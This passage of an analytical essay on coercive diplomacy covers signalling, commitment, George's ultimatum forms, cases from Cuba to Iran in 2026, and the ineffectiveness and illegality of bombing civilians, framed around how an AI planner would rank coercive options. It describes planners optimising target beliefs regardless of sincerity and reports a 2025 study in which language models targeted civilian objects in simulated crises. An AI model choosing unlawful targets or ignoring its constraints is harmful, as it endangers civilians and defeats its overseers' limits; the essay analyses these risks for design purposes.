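Pure sunk costs may also be rare outside the laboratory. Altman and Quek (2024) argue that when governments appear to be burning money to look resolute, they are often shifting the military balance or paying early for a war they may have to fight. If so, a planner's best signals will usually be measures that would be useful in a war. Those measures may also raise *q*, the target's estimate of how likely it is to be harmed even if it complies, which brings back Pauly's assurance dilemma.

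### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked what makes behaviour convincing. He defined a signal as something both sides understand as a message, such as an ambassador's warning or a fleet sailing past the coast. The sender can produce it whether or not it is true. An index is behaviour that the receiver takes as evidence because it thinks the sender can't fake it. *Robert Jervis: Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that signals can come "on the cheap", whereas indices require too much sacrifice for that or are too bound up with what the actor fundamentally is.

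Whether something counts as an index depends on what the receiver believes, and those beliefs can change. In testimony that Quek cites, the American general Carl Spaatz treated Soviet shelter-building as one of the best indicators of Moscow's intentions, since a government expecting war would want to protect its people. Schelling, however, recommended using civil defence to make a demonstration in a crisis. Once a government knows the other side is counting its shelters, it can build some for show, and a careful observer will then trust shelters less.

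Jervis also pointed out that some of the best-known signals of the Cold War cost little to send. Kennedy's military measures over Berlin in 1961 hardly improved the American position, and the blockade of Cuba could have been a bluff. Quek answers that such measures contained reducible or installment costs that earlier theorists had overlooked. That is plausible for the Cuban blockade, which Kennedy expected to last for months. But hidden costs are easy to find after a signal has worked, and the argument would be stronger if someone had predicted from the costs alone which signals would succeed.

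### Giving up the option to retreat

Schelling's best-known advice in *The Art of Commitment* was to make retreat impossible. The enemy knows that an army with a bridge behind it may run if he keeps advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to consider what cornered soldiers will do. Like the driver who parks across a road, the army has left the other side with the last chance to avoid a clash.

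Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. If attacked, they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to rescue them. The move therefore also committed Washington to an island that it might have been happy to see fall in 1949. In West Berlin, the United States committed itself by stationing 7,000 troops there. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack could have killed them, and no president could have left their deaths unanswered.

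Governments can also stake their reputation. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on defending Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling saw the resolution, together with a treaty, as a public ceremony that made abandoning the island intolerably damaging. He warned that a country can do this only so often, because if Congress passed such resolutions for every small territory, they would all become less credible.

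Some governments restricted in advance which orders their officers would obey. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. An invader would therefore gain little by forcing a captured cabinet to surrender. But officers might also have disbelieved a free cabinet that wanted a ceasefire. French commentators went further and proposed putting their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. Other governments have made threats credible by deliberately risking disaster.

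All these devices take away a choice that the government may later want. Schelling saw that this conflicts with military planners' habit of keeping as many options open as possible. The habit is sensible when the future is uncertain, but an adversary looks for the option that the government has failed to close. Western governments had committed themselves unmistakably to West Berlin but only vaguely to the city as a whole, and when the Berlin Wall went up, they decided that they were not obliged to knock it down.

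### Do audiences punish empty threats?

The television promise in the island example works only if voters punish a leader who backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) presents evidence of it from survey experiments. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to stop an invasion and then stayed out than of one who stayed out from the start.

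Researchers had less success finding audience costs in real crises. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen confrontations between great powers and, as Quek notes, found hardly any in which audience costs played much of a role. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found much the same in crises since 1945. They argued that leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters may also want their country to stand firm even if nobody has made an explicit threat. Snyder and Borghard also found that authoritarian adversaries don't think about democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

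The usual reply is that if the punishment is severe, leaders will take care to avoid it, so historians will see few leaders punished. Fearon (2002) showed how such selection effects can distort the record of deterrent threats, and warned that they can arise wherever the people whose choices produce a case also influence its outcome. Selection explains why punished leaders are scarce, but it does less to explain why adversaries so rarely seem to have noticed that a leader would be punished for backing down. A penalty the target doesn't notice can't change its estimate of *p*. Audience costs may well be real but still be poor signals, because a leader who fears them will choose vague words.

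Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in 2016 that some of the disapproval in these experiments is for making a threat at all, and a leader who carries out the threat still faces it. On present evidence, a planner should treat a public promise as a modest addition to a threat that has other support. It should not assume that only democracies can make such a promise, because several studies have found that authoritarian leaders face domestic penalties too.

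### Does backing down ruin a reputation?

Schelling thought that a government's commitments depend on one another, so the United States had to respond in one place or the Soviets would not believe it would respond in another. Fearon noted that the same reasoning can lead a small nation such as Finland to fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

Jonathan Mercer disputed this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War. People tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. They therefore call an adversary resolute when it stands firm, but if it backs down they put that down to the situation, so it doesn't get a reputation for weakness. Similarly, Daryl Press concluded in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time,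 not by what its maker did in the past. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but American and British officials did not take his threats less seriously, because Soviet power was growing.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied to Mercer and Press in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Mercer and Press had studied leaders already in a crisis, and if reputation mainly affects whether anyone starts a crisis, its influence would be hard to see in those cases. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo analyzed many disputes statistically and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

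Both sides may be right. In a serious crisis, leaders have plenty of fresh information about power and interests, so past behavior adds little. In quieter times they have less of this information, so past behavior may matter more. But a country that backs down may also be weak in ways the statistics don't measure, and that weakness could itself attract challenges. The evidence supports allowing for some future harm when a government abandons a threat, but not fighting an otherwise pointless war to avoid that harm.

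### Scoring a signal

A signal's value depends on what the receiver infers from it. Suppose the target believes that a resolved coercer always carries out its threat, that an irresolute one never does, and that this coercer is equally likely to be either, so *p* is 0.5. Suppose also that the threatened harm *H* is 100, the loss from giving way *D* is 50, and *q* is 0.1. The left side of the inequality, (*p* − *q*)*H*, is then 40, which is less than *D*, so the target refuses.

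The government then sends an aircraft carrier. If the target thinks a resolved government would send one nine times in ten and an irresolute one three times in ten, *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The left side is now 65, and the target should give way. But if the navy sends a carrier to those waters every autumn, both kinds of government are equally likely to have sent it, so *p* stays at 0.5 and the target still refuses, even though the deployment costs just as much.

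A planner that scores signals by cost or tonnage would rate the two deployments equally. To tell them apart, it has to estimate what the target thinks an irresolute government would have done, which varies from target to target. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested costly signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both sinking costs and tying hands made a threat more believable, but how much depended on the politicians' general outlook on foreign policy. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) found that costly signals of cooperation mostly reassured the people who needed reassurance least. Yarhi-Milo argues elsewhere that political leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different indicators, even within one government.

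If the objective is the target's belief, the planner is rewarded for raising *p* whether or not its government is actually resolved, so it will recommend the carrier in both cases. If the target learns this, or works it out after a few crises, it will treat the carrier like the autumn visit. The planner can protect the value of its signals only by sometimes declining to send one, and a score that covers one crisis at a time gives it no credit for that.

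The island example also suggests that the government should record what the issue is worth before the planner proposes any commitment. It should then reject any penalty for retreating that is large enough to make it fight for something worth less than it would lose in the war. Otherwise, once the government has made its promise, a planner that compares only the remaining options will correctly calculate that fighting is better than retreating, and it will recommend a war over something worth 15.

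A planner will also find it easier to look resolute than to look restrained. Yoder argues that a sincere threatener loses nothing by tying its hands, whereas common signals of good intentions, such as cutting forces, leave even a sincere government more exposed. Domestic audiences do little to make assurances believable, since experiments suggest that they punish a broken assurance to an adversary less than an empty threat, or not at all. A planner looking for signals that a sincere sender loses little by sending will therefore find many ways to raise *p* and few to lower *q*.

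## Ultimatum, try-and-see and turning the screw

A government with a believable threat still has to decide what to ask for, how long to wait, and what to do if the target doesn't comply. The political scientist Alexander George studied those choices by comparing real crises. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) examined American pressure in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. The second edition (George and Simons, 1994) added Japan before Pearl Harbor, Nicaragua, Libya and Iraq.

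George used "coercive diplomacy" for efforts to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already begun. He excluded threats that make a victim hand over something of value, which he called blackmail. "Compellence" covered both, and he thought it also suggested relying mainly on threats, when persuasion and concessions often help too. The distinction matters in practice because a government resisting an encroachment can claim legitimacy, which helps it win support at home and abroad and sometimes helps persuade the opponent to back down. But the target's inequality is the same whether the coercer is resisting an encroachment or committing blackmail. A planner instructed to obtain concessions has no reason to avoid blackmail unless its objective rules it out.

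The easiest defensive demand for an opponent to meet is to stop what it is doing. Undoing what it has already done is harder, and changing its own government is hardest. George thought this last demand stretched the concept of coercive diplomacy to its limits. Any force should be "exemplary", just enough to show that more may follow. In April 1961 Kennedy ordered the American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms, which hurt nobody but suggested that the United States might intervene.

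A coercer chooses the demand, its urgency, the punishment to threaten, and whether to offer an inducement. The demand affects both sides' motivation. Asking for more raises *D*, what the target loses by giving way. It can also lower *p*, because the target may doubt that the coercer would fight for something it hardly needs. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles but not of Castro, which limited the dispute to what mattered most to Washington.

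### Four forms as decision rules

George distinguished four forms of coercive diplomacy. He did not write them as algorithms, but a planner would need something like this:

| Form | First step | What the coercer watches | What triggers the next step | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | State a demand, a deadline and a punishment | Compliance by the deadline | The deadline passes | The target complies, or the coercer carries out the punishment |
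| Tacit ultimatum | State a demand and let deployments or events imply the rest | Compliance, and signs that the target knows time is short | The implied moment arrives | As for an ultimatum |
| Try-and-see | State a demand and take one limited step, with no deadline | Any change in the target's behaviour | The coercer judges that the step has failed | The target complies, or the coercer gives up or changes form |
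| Turning the screw | Warn that pressure will rise in stages and apply the first | Compliance at each stage | A stage ends without compliance | The target complies, or the stages run out |

If the target defies an ultimatum, the coercer must act or be seen to back down. George and Simons list four ways an ultimatum can go wrong. The target may think it is a bluff, find acceptance too humiliating, start the war itself, or comply just enough to weaken the pressure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American officials feared that a partial Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait would weaken the pressure on Saddam Hussein.

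In 1941 the United States wanted Japan to leave China, but Roosevelt had long avoided cutting off Japan's oil because he expected that to provoke an attack. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, refused the export licences anyway, and Roosevelt let the refusal stand. Because Japan's forces depended on American oil, the embargo amounted to a tacit ultimatum, and Japan chose war. Acheson had changed the form of coercion by the way he carried out a policy, and software could do the same if it controlled how a policy was carried out.

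Try-and-see is easier to abandon, but the target may conclude that no further pressure will follow. Early in the Laos crisis, Kennedy signalled that he would accept a neutral Laos. The Communist governments rejected the American proposal, and their allies in Laos launched a major offensive. George and Simons speculate that this taught Kennedy to show resolve in Cuba before discussing concessions.

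Turning the screw gives the target time to adapt. Suppose the target would lose 20 at each of five stages, 100 in total, and would lose 50 by giving way. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the left side of the inequality is 80, so the target should comply. But if it responds to the first stage by dispersing its factories and finding new suppliers, it might lose only 10 at each later stage. The total then falls to 60 and the left side to 48, so the target does better to hold out, even if it believes every warning.

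### The conditions George thought mattered

George and Simons named eight conditions that favour success:

- a clear objective
- strong motivation on the coercer's side
- a target that believes the coercer cares more than it does
- a target that feels the matter is urgent
- strong leadership
- adequate domestic and international support
- a target that fears escalation it could not accept
- clear terms of settlement.

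They judged Laos and Cuba to be successes, Japan, Vietnam and Iraq to be failures, and Libya and Nicaragua to be ambiguous. Four conditions seemed especially important to them: the target's beliefs about motivation, urgency and escalation, and clear terms of settlement. Only Laos and Cuba had all four, and no other case clearly had more than one.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each of the eight conditions contributed. Kennedy also achieved both successes, against the same Soviet leader and within two years. The list works better as a set of questions than as a formula. George warned that his model could not predict outcomes. Prediction would require measuring the size of the demand, the target's motivation and the target's view of the threat, and then specifying how they interact. He thought this "difficult, if not impossible", but a planner that ranks coercive options by expected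 success would have to attempt it.

George and Simons also concluded that skill can exploit favourable conditions but cannot replace them. A staff that asks a planner for the best way to coerce a government will get a plan even when every plan is bad, so the options have to include not using coercion.

### Cuba: from blockade to deadline

Kennedy's blockade of Cuba began as try-and-see. It took effect on Wednesday, 24 October 1962, after he had moved the interception line closer to the island to give Soviet leaders more time. The nearest Soviet ships stopped or turned back that morning. Kennedy let a tanker through, and on Friday the navy boarded a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter, which enforced the blockade without directly affronting Moscow. The blockade was also something of a tacit ultimatum, which needed no date because a captain who kept sailing would reach the line.

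The quarantine stopped shipments, but at least 30 missiles were already in Cuba (the true figure was 42), and crews were working fast to make them ready. A planner that scored the operation by ships turned back would have reported success on Wednesday, even though the time Kennedy had allowed for reflection also gave the crews time to prepare the missiles.

On Friday President Kennedy began to turn the screw, ordering more low-level flights and preparations to extend the embargo to fuel. He changed his approach again on Saturday, after a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles, or it would remove them itself. Robert Kennedy denied that this was an ultimatum, though George and colleagues point out that it had every element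 of one. The president also offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and, as historians later established, a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday.

The Cuban missile crisis supports combining a deadline with an inducement, but we can't tell from it how much either contributed, because the blockade had already shown American resolve and US forces were gathering for an invasion. Keeping the ultimatum private probably helped too, since Khrushchev could present his decision as an exchange.

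### Rolling Thunder

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, began in March 1965 and lasted until November 1968. Lyndon Johnson wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South, and he raised the pressure gradually. George and Simons suggest that he gave no ultimatum because it might have been exposed as a bluff. If Hanoi had rejected it, he would not have wanted to order all-out attacks that might bring in China or the Soviet Union.

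The campaign escalated in stages, as in turning the screw, but Hanoi never received a clear demand with a clear schedule of what would follow. Simons found that the administration's demands on Hanoi were opaque because it was addressing several audiences at once. George and Simons classify the effort in early 1965 as try-and-see, with a brief attempt to go further.

Encouraged by Beijing, Hanoi's leaders apparently took the bombing as an attempt to improve the American position for negotiations and concluded that the Americans did not mean to persevere. The pauses in the bombing fitted that interpretation. Johnson stopped the bombing for about five days in May 1965 and for 37 days from Christmas Eve, hoping to draw Hanoi into talks. Hanoi dismissed both pauses as deceptions and insisted that the bombing end unconditionally. A pause intended as an offer may look to the side under attack like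 a sign that the coercer is losing heart or preparing a larger attack.

The inducement failed as well. In a speech in April 1965 Johnson offered development aid for the region, and he said privately that Ho Chi Minh could not resist it. George and Simons suspect that Hanoi saw the offer as a public bribe to abandon the Viet Cong, its allies in the South. North Vietnam's leaders could accept a neutral Laos in 1961 because it did not affect their main goal. Now Washington was asking them to give up the unification of their country when they thought it was close.

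Some American commanders argued that heavier bombing at the start would have worked. Their objection to gradual pressure has some force, because the North would have had less time to disperse its fuel and repair its roads. But speed would not have changed how much Hanoi valued unification, which staffs could not measure by counting sorties and wrecked bridges.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Donald Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose negotiations on a new nuclear agreement. Khamenei rebuffed him in public, but indirect talks began in Oman in April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and Trump said that this was day 61 of a sixty-day ultimatum. On 19 June the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. American bombers struck three nuclear sites two days later.

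The threats resumed in early 2026. They first concerned a deadly crackdown on protesters and then the nuclear programme, according to The Media Line's *President Trump Gives Iran ‘10-15’ Days To Accept a Deal*. Fox News' *President Trump Gives Iran 15 Days to Reach a Deal* (2026) reported that the United States and Israel also wanted Iran to give up its long-range missiles, stop supporting armed groups abroad and stop using force against protesters. Iran had already refused the demands on missiles and armed groups. Anyone in Tehran would have found it hard to say which concessions would be enough.

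On 19 February Trump set a deadline of 10 to 15 days and warned of "really bad things", and Tehran threatened to retaliate against American bases (Reuters, *Trump warns Iran of ‘bad things’ if no deal made*, 2026). He declined to say what the bad things were. George thought a threat did not have to be spelled out if visible forces backed it, and two aircraft carriers backed this one. But large forces can undermine assurance. In RUSI's *Iran deal prospects will be clear within 10 days* (2026), the analyst Matthew Savill asked what the build-up was for, and it appeared to give Trump the option of a wide-ranging bombing campaign.

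The next day Trump said limited strikes were possible, while Iran's foreign minister said he expected to have a proposed deal ready within days (Amiri and Kim, 2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Trump appealed to Iranians to "take over your government" (PBS News, *Read Trump's full statement on Iran attacks*, 2026). The attack came nine days after he set the deadline, before even the shorter limit had run out.

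A planner would probably log this as a failed ultimatum because Iran had not complied when the war began, but that would be a poor lesson to learn, since Iran still had time left and said it was drafting an offer. Washington may also have decided on war already, in which case the deadline mainly concealed the date. If Iranian leaders suspected that Washington really aimed to remove them, compliance offered them little protection, and *q* was close to *p*.

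Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records that Trump set another deadline during the war, on 21 March, giving Iran 48 hours to fully reopen the Strait of Hormuz or have its energy infrastructure attacked. He then postponed the attacks twice, by five days and by ten. On 6 April Iran rejected an American 15-point peace plan and responded with ten points of its own, and two days later the two sides agreed to a two-week truce. A memorandum in June raised hopes of a settlement, but by late August the talks had stalled. ABC News' *US marks 6 months of war with Iran* (2026) reports that Trump had predicted a war of four to five weeks.

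Striking before a deadline and postponing one both make compliance less attractive to the next target. An early strike gives that target less reason to think that complying in time will protect it, so *q* rises. A postponement gives it less reason to fear the deadline, so *p* falls.

### How often it works

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, counted 37 attempts by Western states between 1990 and 2005 to stop aggression, weapons programmes or terrorism. Only five brought lasting success, and two of those, Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2003, needed no force. Ten brought compliance that did not last, 18 failed, and four were unclear or unfinished. The success rate is 14 per cent if compliance has to last and 41 per cent if it doesn't. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five studies, which found that compellence succeeds about 35 per cent of the time.

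Jakobsen proposed an "ideal policy" with four parts: a credible threat to defeat the opponent or deny its aims quickly and at little cost, a deadline, an assurance against further demands, and an inducement. Western states met this standard in six of their 21 attempts to stop aggression, and those six attempts all won at least temporary compliance. Jakobsen mostly blames failure on Western governments, which lacked the will or means to make such threats, or made them without adequate inducements and assurances.

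He also writes that coercive diplomacy is guaranteed to fail against determined opponents without the ideal policy, which is too strong. By his own account, Libya gave up its weapons programmes without that policy in place. His tables also count Iraq's 1996 withdrawal from its Kurdish region as a success, though it followed a cruise missile attack with no deadline or inducement. Whoever decides whether a threat was "credible" usually knows how the case ended. George warned against explaining a failure by saying that the threat was not credible or potent enough, unless evidence from inside both governments supports that explanation.

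The count depends on how researchers divide up events. Jakobsen splits Bosnia into seven attempts, though each one affected what the Serbs expected from the next. The U.S. Institute of Peace, announcing Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, counted only eight American uses since the end of the Cold War. The count also depends on where researchers draw the line between limited force and war. Jakobsen counts Kosovo in 1999 as a costly success, despite eleven weeks of bombing, because Serbia could still have fought on when it gave in.

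For a demand that has to hold, 14 per cent is a sensible starting estimate of the chance of success against the kind of opponent Jakobsen studied, one that has already acted despite the risk of a military response. The estimate is probably too low for less committed targets.

### What each attempt teaches the target

A planner that doesn't know what will make a government comply might try something small, observe the response and adjust, as much of machine learning does. This would work against the bridge from the first section, which can't study the attacker and adapt, but each step gives a government evidence about how far the coercer will go.

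Suppose a target thinks a coercer is equally likely to be determined or limited. A determined coercer is certain to carry out its full threat, and a limited one is certain to stop short, so *p* is 0.5. With *H* at 100, *D* at 30 and *q* at 0.1, the left side of the inequality is 40, and the target would comply. The planner then recommends a mild first strike to see what happens. The target believes that a limited coercer would always start mildly, but that a determined one would do so only four times in ten. After the strike, *p* falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The left side is now 19, and the target refuses. The planner records that mild strikes don't work, although its own test caused the refusal.

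A first step can also raise *p* if the target expected less, as the blockade of Cuba seems to have done. The planner therefore needs to estimate what the target expected before it can interpret the response.

Offers can also reveal a government's limits. On 26 October 1962, a Soviet embassy official asked an American journalist whether Washington would promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The administration quickly replied that it was interested. The next morning, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. One explanation George and colleagues consider is that the quick reply showed Soviet leaders they could ask for more.

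A planner could penalize each step for the information it gives away, and could learn more from past crises and private talks before using any force. Neither would prevent a target from learning the planner's rule for easing pressure. If pressure eases whenever satellites detect a convoy leaving, the target can send a convoy out before each new stage and bring it back afterwards.

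## Hurting civilians as a means of pressure

Every form of coercive diplomacy must threaten some harm, and a planner told to apply maximum pressure has to work out what would hurt most. It would search for the largest *H* in the inequality (*p* − *q*)*H* > *D*. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a coercer "needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him". Their own people are among the things most governments treasure.

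Schelling gave an example from the Mexican War. In 1847, after American guns had shelled Vera Cruz for two days, foreign consuls asked General Winfield Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused and said his troops would fire on anyone who tried to get out. He was counting on the trapped civilians to help make the city surrender. A planner that maximizes pressure could reach the same decision without being designed to be cruel, since an evacuation would lower its score.

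### Does it work?

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued between the world wars that bombing cities would save lives in the long run. He expected terrified civilians to rise up and force their government to give in (*Air Power, Coercion, and Dual-Use Infrastructure*, 2008). In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) tested that idea against the historical record. He distinguished punishment, which increases the harm a target suffers for resisting, usually by hurting civilians, from denial, which shows the target that its armed forces can't achieve what it is fighting for.

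Pape studied all 33 strategic air campaigns that he could identify between 1917 and 1991, and split some of them where conditions changed, which gave 40 cases. He rated the danger to civilians as high if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite precautions. He rated military vulnerability as high if the target could no longer be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory, even with extra effort. A case counted as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat. Four cases involved nuclear threats, and all four succeeded. These are the results for the other 36:

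| | High military vulnerability | Lower military vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| High danger to civilians | 4 successes in 6 | 0 in 6 |
| Lower danger to civilians | 8 successes in 9 | 0 in 15 |

The success rate is one in three in both rows, so greater danger to civilians did not change it. Conventional campaigns succeeded only when the target was also in serious military trouble.

Pape's explanation is that conventional bombs do less damage than a determined country can bear. By his figures, the bombing of Japan killed 900,000 people out of 70 million, yet only about 8 per cent of industrial workers were absent in 1945. Governments also evacuate cities and find substitutes for what they have lost. Civilians under heavy bombing mostly concentrate on surviving, and they direct most of their anger at the attacker. In Germany, 48 per cent of people in heavily bombed towns said they trusted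 their national leaders, against 62 per cent in unbombed towns, a real drop but far short of a revolt.

Denial works by lowering *D*, the right side of the inequality. When a government yields a province, it gives up its chance of keeping the province by fighting. Suppose the province is worth 100 and the government puts that chance at 80 per cent, so *D* is 80. If *p* − *q* is 0.5 and *H* is 80, the left side is 40 and the government refuses. Heavier bombing of its cities might raise *H* to 120 and the left side to 60, which still isn't enough. But if the coercer wrecks the supply lines of the army holding the province, the chance of keeping it might fall to 30 per cent. *D* is then 30, which is below the original 40, so the government should yield even though the threat to its cities hasn't grown.

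Pape used this reasoning to explain the results of American bombing in Vietnam. Rolling Thunder could do little against the guerrilla war Hanoi was supporting in the 1960s. By 1972 Hanoi had switched to a conventional invasion, which needed fuel, trucks and roads. American bombing that year killed fewer civilians than the earlier campaign, but it helped stop the invasion and won at least a modest settlement.

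Pape wrote in *Hammer and Anvil*, his 2022 restatement, however, that a coercer who succeeds through denial usually saves little time or cost compared with winning the war outright. Denial can also be hard to tell from brute force while it is going on, since both involve destroying an army's ability to fight.

### Later tests and objections

*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) analysed attempts at air coercion from 1917 to 1999 with a statistical model that weighed several factors at once. It covered 53 cases, 19 of them successful, according to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Military vulnerability made success more likely, while civilian vulnerability had no effect. Success was also less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. These findings support Pape, but they are only partly independent of his work because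 the two studies cover much of the same history.

In *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, Byman and Waxman (2000) argued for asking whether the added force made a concession more likely, rather than whether air power can coerce by itself, since a government under bombardment is also weighing the ground war, its allies and its public at home. They would measure the result on a scale instead of as success or failure. On this view, attacks on infrastructure that would fail alone might still add to other pressures, for example by making a regime fear unrest. The main case in dispute is the 1999 air war against Serbia.

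Venable and Lukasik (2021), two historians who teach at the US Air Force's staff college, had a different objection to the coding. In *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, they pointed out that Pape scored Germany in 1945 as a failure because Allied troops had to fight all the way to Berlin, even though bombing had made their advance much easier. Changing that score would support Pape's theory, which predicted a German surrender. They also argued that his categories overlap in practice, but agreed that punishment is unlikely to make civilians turn on their leaders.

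A more serious problem is that air forces often turn to punishment after other methods have failed. The National Interest's *Sky High* describes how American airmen in Korea adopted a strategy called "Air Pressure" after attacks on supply lines had disappointed them and as the peace talks dragged on. Their targets came to include hydroelectric plants, irrigation dams and almost every city and town in the North. If attackers save punishment for the most stubborn opponents, it will seem less effective than it is. Pape also knew how each case had ended when he judged how vulnerable the target's army had been. Both problems make the gap between the table's columns less certain, though neither is evidence that punishment works well.

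Ukraine provides newer evidence about one step in Douhet's argument, the effect of violence on public opinion. Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Red lines versus negotiables*, surveyed Ukrainians in July 2022 and May 2023. In the first survey, people who had come under gunfire, hidden in bomb shelters or seen others injured were somewhat more open to certain concessions. By the second, support for a negotiated settlement had fallen, especially among those who had lost relatives or friends. Public opinion matters more directly here than in most wars, because President Zelensky has said that any compromise would need a referendum.

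*The Geography of Coercion*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that reported damage from Russia's missile and drone campaign rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, polls showed Ukrainians becoming slightly more willing to give up territory. However, Kyzym's *Bombing to Lose*, a 2026 conference paper, compared people interviewed just before a strike on civilian infrastructure with people interviewed after one, and found tentative signs that strikes made them less willing to concede. Something else presumably moved the polls, perhaps American pressure for a deal. An AI planner that learned only from the damage and polling trends would treat the strikes as effective.

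The evidence is strong enough to justify distrusting any planner that recommends bombing civilians to win territory, but it supports much weaker conclusions about small demands. Pape expects punishment to work when the target has little at stake. He left such cases out of his count, including a 1934 British bombing campaign in Aden to make Quteibi tribal leaders pay a fine of five hundred dollars and hand over some raiders. An accurate planner would therefore sometimes find that hurting civilians scores best, so the rule against it can't depend on the tactic failing.

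### What the law forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The Charter's two exceptions are self-defence, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs (Article 51), and force that the Security Council authorizes under Chapter VII. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful.

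A promise to resist invasion is lawful, but a threat to bomb a country until it signs a treaty usually is not. Some ultimatums are lawful, such as the one in November 1990, when the Security Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Governments still disagree about how far self-defence extends before an attack has begun.

Once states are at war, the main rules come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians as such. It also forbids "acts or threats of violence the primary purpose of which is to spread terror" among the civilian population. A threat can break this rule even if nobody carries it out. Douhet's plan to frighten a population into revolt would break it, but an attack on a barracks that also frightens civilians would not, because spreading fear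 is not the attack's primary purpose.

Article 52(2) limits attacks on objects to military objectives, which must meet two tests. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must make "an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Even if an object meets both tests, Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

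The United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, while Russia, China, Britain and France are. Customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding, holds non-parties to most of the same rules. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that the rules on terror, military objectives and excessive harm were all customary law. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal agreed about the terror rule in 2006, in a case over the siege of Sarajevo. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also forbids threats meant mainly to terrorize civilians. But the United States reads "military objective" more broadly than most of its allies do, and includes some objects that sustain a war effort economically, such as oil that pays for an enemy's weapons.

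Signing a treaty does not reliably change how armies fight. Valentino, Huth and Croco examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not. The designers of an AI planner would themselves have to build in a limit on harming civilians.

### A constraint or a penalty

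Designers could write the limit on civilian harm as a hard constraint, which removes forbidden options before the planner ranks anything, or as a penalty, which keeps those options but subtracts points for the harm. Penalties are attractive because they are easy to add to a score and let the planner distinguish a plan that might kill two people from one that might kill two thousand.

Suppose a planner compares two ways to win a concession. Cutting an army's fuel supply has a 30 per cent chance of success and no expected civilian deaths. Bombing a city's waterworks has a 50 per cent chance, by the planner's estimate, and would kill 200 civilians. The planner's score drops by one point for every ten civilian deaths. If the concession is worth 50 points, the fuel plan scores 15 and the waterworks plan scores 25 − 20, or 5. If the concession is worth 500, the fuel plan scores 150 and the waterworks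 plan 230. The planner switches to the waterworks when the concession is worth more than 100 points.

Doubling the penalty only moves that point to 200. Any finite penalty has such a point, and governments reach it in their worst crises, when they value winning most. The estimate of 50 per cent is also probably too high, since Pape found that leaders habitually overestimate what coercion will achieve. Under a penalty, that mistake could lead to 200 deaths, whereas a constraint would rule out targeting the waterworks whatever the estimate.

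The law uses both absolute constraints and weighing. No military gain can justify attacking or terrorizing civilians. The rule on excessive harm weighs civilian harm against the military advantage of the attack, excluding the political value of any concession it might win. A planner could follow the same order, first removing unlawful targets and then weighing incidental harm against military advantage alone.

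A written instruction is a weak constraint on a planner built on a language model, because the model may not follow it. Models may also choose unlawful targets without being prompted to. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), three models, since superseded, played 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. A separate check that rejects unlawful plans before a commander sees them would be safer than relying on an instruction.

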